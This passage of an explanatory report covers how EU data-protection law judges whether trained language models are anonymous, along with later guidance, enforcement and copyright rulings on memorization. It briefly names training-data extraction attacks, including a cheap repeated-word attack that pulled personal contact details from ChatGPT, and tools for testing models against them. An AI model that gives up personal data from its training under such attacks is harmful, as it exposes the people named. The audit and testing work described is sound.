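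The test applies to each person, so a low average rate of memorization isn't enough to pass. A model could reproduce almost none of its training data and still fail because it reveals one person's address. The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant", so authorities have considerable discretion. But the 2023 version of ChatGPT would have had difficulty passing, because an attack that cost $200 and needed no special access had revealed contact details. The opinion cites Nasr and colleagues' study among the research on what outsiders can infer from models.

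Output filters can make a query less likely to return personal data, but they don't stop someone who has the weights from extracting it directly. The EDPB wants authorities to consider both queries and direct extraction, and to take into account that the model could be disclosed unintentionally. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers therefore can't assume that nobody else will obtain them.

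An authority may expect more testing of a publicly available model, which an unknown number of people can attack, than of one that only employees can use. This is a reasonable general rule, but a company that trains on sensitive records still has to consider curious employees. In either case, passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. For example, the standard extraction test found almost nothing in ChatGPT before the repeated-word attack succeeded in extracting training data.

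A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to document that claim. If a data protection authority can't confirm that the developer took effective measures to make the model anonymous, it can conclude that the developer has broken the GDPR's accountability rules.

A model that fails the test isn't necessarily illegal. The developer needs a legal basis for using the data, often a "legitimate interest" that people's rights and interests don't override. People can then object to the use of their data. A different company that deploys the model should check whether the developer used the data lawfully, and the greater the risks of its own use, the more carefully it should check. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the original violation shouldn't affect the model's later use, so evidence about extraction can determine whether the violation continues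 to cause legal problems.

### Data-protection decisions since the opinion

The meaning of "anonymous" has since shifted. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), in EDPS v SRB the EU Court of Justice endorsed a "relative" approach, under which the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted on 7 July, follow this approach.

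For language models, this could mean that a model is personal data for a developer who has the weights and training set, but anonymous for a customer who can only send it questions through a strict filter. Authorities might not accept this, because the assessment in the 2024 opinion also covers what other people could do with the model. The new guidelines are meant to replace guidance from 2014 that the opinion relied on, so the final version could change how authorities apply the test.

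On the same day, the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The public consultation closed on 30 October. Barnea Jaffa Lande's *EDPB Issues Draft Guidelines on Web Scraping for Generative AI Training* explains that, under the draft, a company can't collect personal data for training merely because anyone can read it online.

The draft also gives developers a reason to reduce memorization even if they can't make a model anonymous. When a developer relies on legitimate interest, the EDPB (2026) would count several measures in its favour, including excluding certain sources, deleting personal data as early as possible, and guarding against memorization, regurgitation and attacks. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) notes that the board accepts that developers can't easily make a model unlearn data, but argues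 that some of the board's requirements don't reflect this. Because unlearning is difficult, it is more important for the people affected that developers exclude their data before training.

Enforcement has been limited. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several GDPR violations, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. Regulators are also developing their own tests. In February 2026, France's data protection authority invited organizations to try PANAME, an open-source program that Gibson Dunn's *Europe* (2026) says can run extraction and re-identification tests on models. It could make audits easier to compare, but it can only detect weaknesses to the attacks it includes.

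### The same factual question in copyright law

Copyright cases also depend on whether a model contains its training text. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, in a case about song lyrics in OpenAI's models. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court found the lyrics reproducibly contained in versions 4 and 4o of ChatGPT and treated this memorization as copying. The court had compared the training lyrics with the outputs and, according to PwC's *LG München*, ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that OpenAI's appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the same court reached a similar conclusion about the music generator Suno. That judgment was also not final. An English court had taken the opposite view of an image model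 in Getty Images v Stability AI. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if extracting the work is straightforward, though they consider this unsatisfactory as policy. (Lemley has previously represented AI companies in copyright cases.) This standard would be easier for developers to meet than the EDPB's. If an attacker needed thousands of attempts to extract a passage, a US court might decide that the model contains no copy of it, while a European authority could still find extraction too likely for the model to count as anonymous.
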